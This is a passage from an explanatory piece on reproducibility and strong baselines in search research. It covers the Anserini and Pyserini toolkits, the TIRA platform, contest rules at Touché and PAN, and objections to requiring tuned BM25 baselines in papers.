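Anserini, the free toolkit Lin used to tune BM25, is built on Lucene, search software that companies such as Bloomberg and Target use. Lin recommends that researchers adopt Lucene as a common foundation, partly because many professional programmers maintain it. Pyserini offers similar tools for Python. Both toolkits include the commands needed to repeat standard experiments, so a researcher can copy a few lines to get a reasonable baseline and then tune it.

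Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues used the two toolkits to rerun four published BRIGHT baselines and got average scores within 0.3 points of the originals. They first had to work out that the original researchers had used an unusual version of BM25. Shared software makes such details easier to find, because anyone can read and rerun the code.

Sharing code doesn't always make results reproducible, because programs can stop working when the software they depend on changes. Fröbe and colleagues describe a 2015 effort to preserve seven search systems. Four years later, only one still gave its original results without changes, and researchers could repair two more by hand.

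Teams submit their software to TIRA, a contest platform, as a Docker image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. TIRA runs the program on hidden test data with no internet connection, so the program can't leak the data. The organisers can rerun old entries on new questions, which would make it easy to include last year's winner as a baseline. In 2023, Fröbe and colleagues adapted TIRA for search experiments and ran 50 standard methods on 32 tasks in less than a week, using 1,620 processor cores and 24 graphics cards.

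*SimLab* (2025) lists maintenance, operation and cost as the main challenges of running other people's software. A system that sends its queries to a company's language model needs an internet connection, so this arrangement suits models that teams can package themselves.

Earlier attempts at a permanent leaderboard for search failed. In 2009, Armstrong and colleagues launched one that stored result files, but few people used it. Lin suggested in 2018 that a new leaderboard should run submitted code on hidden test data. Fröbe and colleagues tried to give their leaderboard a better start by including popular collections and ready-made baselines from the beginning.

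### Reporting rules and contest rules

Fröbe and colleagues also mention ir_metadata, a format for describing a search experiment alongside its results. It covers the platform, research goal, implementation, method, people and data. It has no explicit heading for how much each system was tuned, so a checklist for fair comparisons should add the number of settings tried, the number of seeds and the date of any commercial search.

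Some contest rules enforce parts of the procedure. Touché's *Causality Extraction*, a 2026 task, allows each team only one approach per subtask, so teams can't enter many runs and hope for a lucky one. PAN runs contests on topics such as plagiarism and AI-written text. Under the 2026 rules in its *Shared Tasks*, all teams submit through TIRA, and the organisers publish their baselines and scoring programs. Some tasks accept only software and keep the test data secret until after the conference. Teams have submitted more than 1,100 programs to PAN since 2012, according to *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026).

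None of these rules requires a strong baseline. Lin proposed that conferences require one. The chairs could announce that simple word matching doesn't count as a competitive baseline and add to the review form a question about the quality of comparisons. Lin argues that only a rule that applies to everyone can change the incentives that keep baselines weak.

### Objections to demanding strong baselines

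Tuning BM25 takes little computing, so the burden on small teams is a weak reason to skip it. A team that can try only 20 settings for its neural network can still try 760 for BM25. The comparison then favours the baseline, which makes a win for the neural network more convincing. Organisers can also tune the baselines once and share the results.

The objection is stronger when the best existing system has billions of parameters or belongs to a company. Kharazmi and colleagues describe a growing concern that researchers can't get access to the best methods. Their diversification experiment showed that several weaker baselines are a poor substitute. A team without access to the best system can still publish, but should claim only that its method improves the systems it tested.

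Another objection is that reviewers who demand record scores will reject new ideas before anyone has had time to develop them. Lin's example is language modelling, a family of search formulas from the 1990s. These formulas did not clearly work better than BM25 at first, but they gave researchers new ways to think about search. DRMM's first results also showed little sign that it would later improve a strong baseline.

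Conferences in language processing already warn reviewers about this. The 2023 reviewing policy of ACL, the field's main association, says that reviewers often list suggestions as weaknesses. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for several conferences, lists 17 lazy reasons for criticising a paper, including that its results don't beat the latest record. A program now checks reviews for ten of these reasons, including that one, according to ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026).

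Requiring authors to report a strong baseline is compatible with these rules, as long as reviewers don't also require them to beat it. Lin accepts papers that fall short of the best scores if their authors acknowledge this and offer some insight. If conferences required a strong baseline but rejected such papers, authors with promising but unfinished ideas would have a strong reason to hide the comparison.

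A more basic objection is that a score is weak evidence of why a method works. Even a fair comparison tests two whole programs, each with dozens of small choices about text cleaning and settings, so the difference in scores may have nothing to do with the idea the paper proposes. Reporting the strong system's scores with and without the new part helps, because everything else stays the same. Per-query scores also help, since they can show that a method gains only on long queries or on queries that share few words with the relevant documents. To learn more, researchers have to design experiments that test the explanation itself, as Rendle and colleagues did when they used artificial data to find out why neural collaborative filtering lost.
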